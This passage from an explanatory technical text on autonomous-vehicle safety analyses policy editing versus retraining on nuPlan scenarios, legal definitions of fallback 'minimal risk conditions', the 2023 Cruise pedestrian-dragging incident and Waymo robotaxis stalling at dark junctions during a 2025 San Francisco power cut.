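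Guan and Li then ran 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. They compared their method with ordinary retraining, which used the same data but changed the whole network. A scenario counts as unsafe if the car collides or leaves the road.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired, of 244 | Safe scenarios kept safe, of 1,464 | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1,464 | 244 |
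| Retrained | 111 | 871 | 726 |
| Edited | 117 | 1,451 | 140 |

Retraining repaired almost as many scenarios as editing did but made 593 others unsafe, so the retrained car was unsafe in about three times as many scenarios as the original. The gate is therefore the most valuable part of the method. Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but this figure counts only the unsafe scenarios that editing repaired. The reduction is 43% after including the 13 scenarios that editing made unsafe.

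Their proof assumes a deterministic world and exact sets, and the 140 remaining failures show how far the estimates fall short of those conditions. In 42 of the 244 originally unsafe scenarios, the gate never opened. The design also specifies no action for a car that cannot get back to the feasible set. The gate then stays as it was, which may leave the original policy in control as the car heads towards a crash. In a simpler example with a motorway slip road, Guan and Li found states where a safe policy exists but the car cannot return to the original one. A car in such a state needs a fallback that does not lead back to normal driving.

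### What the rules require of a fallback

The usual fallback is to stop, but a car cannot stop safely everywhere. The following driver in the last example needed 142.5 m to stop from 30 m/s. If a car stops in its lane just after a bend and the next driver first sees it from 100 m away, that driver hits it at about 18 m/s.

*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) describes a fallback for city driving that depends on the car's location. If the mask removes every action, the car stops outside the junction or, if it is already inside, drives out as fast as possible. In tests on recordings from three German junctions, the masked car caused no collisions. However, the rule for entering junctions made the car reach its goal much less often, because it did not include right of way and let the car enter only if nobody else could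 occupy the same space. The check on distances within a lane improved the car's success rate.

Regulators call the end of a fallback manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. The official definitions vary in how much they specify:

- **United Nations.** Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver remains available. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must slow down and stop with its hazard lights on, and it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
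- **European Union.** The 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles define the condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.
- **Germany.** The 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires the greatest possible safety for other road users, with due regard to the traffic situation.
- **California.** The state's rules at the time of the Cruise accident in 2023 described a low-risk operating condition that the vehicle enters when its driving system fails.

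None of these definitions ensures that the final state is in a viability kernel. "Minimal" is relative to the other options, so a stop in a live lane can qualify if every other option is riskier. The UN braking limit protects passengers and following traffic but lengthens the stopping distance. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation has allowed since a later amendment, needs 163 m and nine seconds to stop. It has to sense its surroundings, steer and brake throughout, even if it is stopping because a sensor failed.

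### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m (20 feet) at up to 3 m/s. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month.

Legal safety does not cover the first collision, because another driver had made it hard or impossible to avoid. The Cruise car did cause the dragging. In its recall report to the US road-safety regulator, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane. An engineering review for the company found that the woman's legs were visible to a camera, but the software did not track her.

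The state estimate was therefore wrong. No constraint against driving over a person could help while the software had no person in its state. The fallback was wrong too, because it treated moving as safe after a crash that the car did not understand. When the sensors fit several states, an action is safe only if it is safe in all of them:

| Action | Side impact, nobody near | Person under the car |
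|---|---|---|
| Stay still | Safe if following drivers can stop | Safe |
| Pull over | Safe | Unsafe |

Staying still is the better choice on a city street, where following traffic is slow. Cruise changed its software so that the car would stay still after such a collision. The choice is harder on a motorway, because a car that stays in a fast lane may be hit again. The designer then needs sensors that can confirm whether anyone is under the car.

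### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company paused its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request that a remote worker confirm what they detect. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the answers came late and some cars waited in the road.

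Here the state estimate was broadly right, because the cars recognised that the traffic lights were out. The constraint was too strict, because it made some cars wait for permission to do something they could already do. The main error was the fallback of waiting for a person, which is reasonable when one light fails but not in a power cut, when every car needs the same few people.

Suppose 20 workers each answer a request in 30 seconds, so together they handle 40 a minute. If the cars send 30 requests a minute, most get a quick answer. If a power cut raises this to 100, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting and the next one has to wait 15 minutes, a delay that testing one car at one junction with its signals out would not reveal.

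The stationary cars were passively safe, and a car that waits at a dark junction may well be legally safe too, but neither definition covers the harm of blocking an ambulance. To include that harm, the designer has to add a signal for blocking the road and give the car another action, such as crossing slowly as at a four-way stop or parking in a side street. The designer also has to test the remaining fallback with the whole fleet using it at once.
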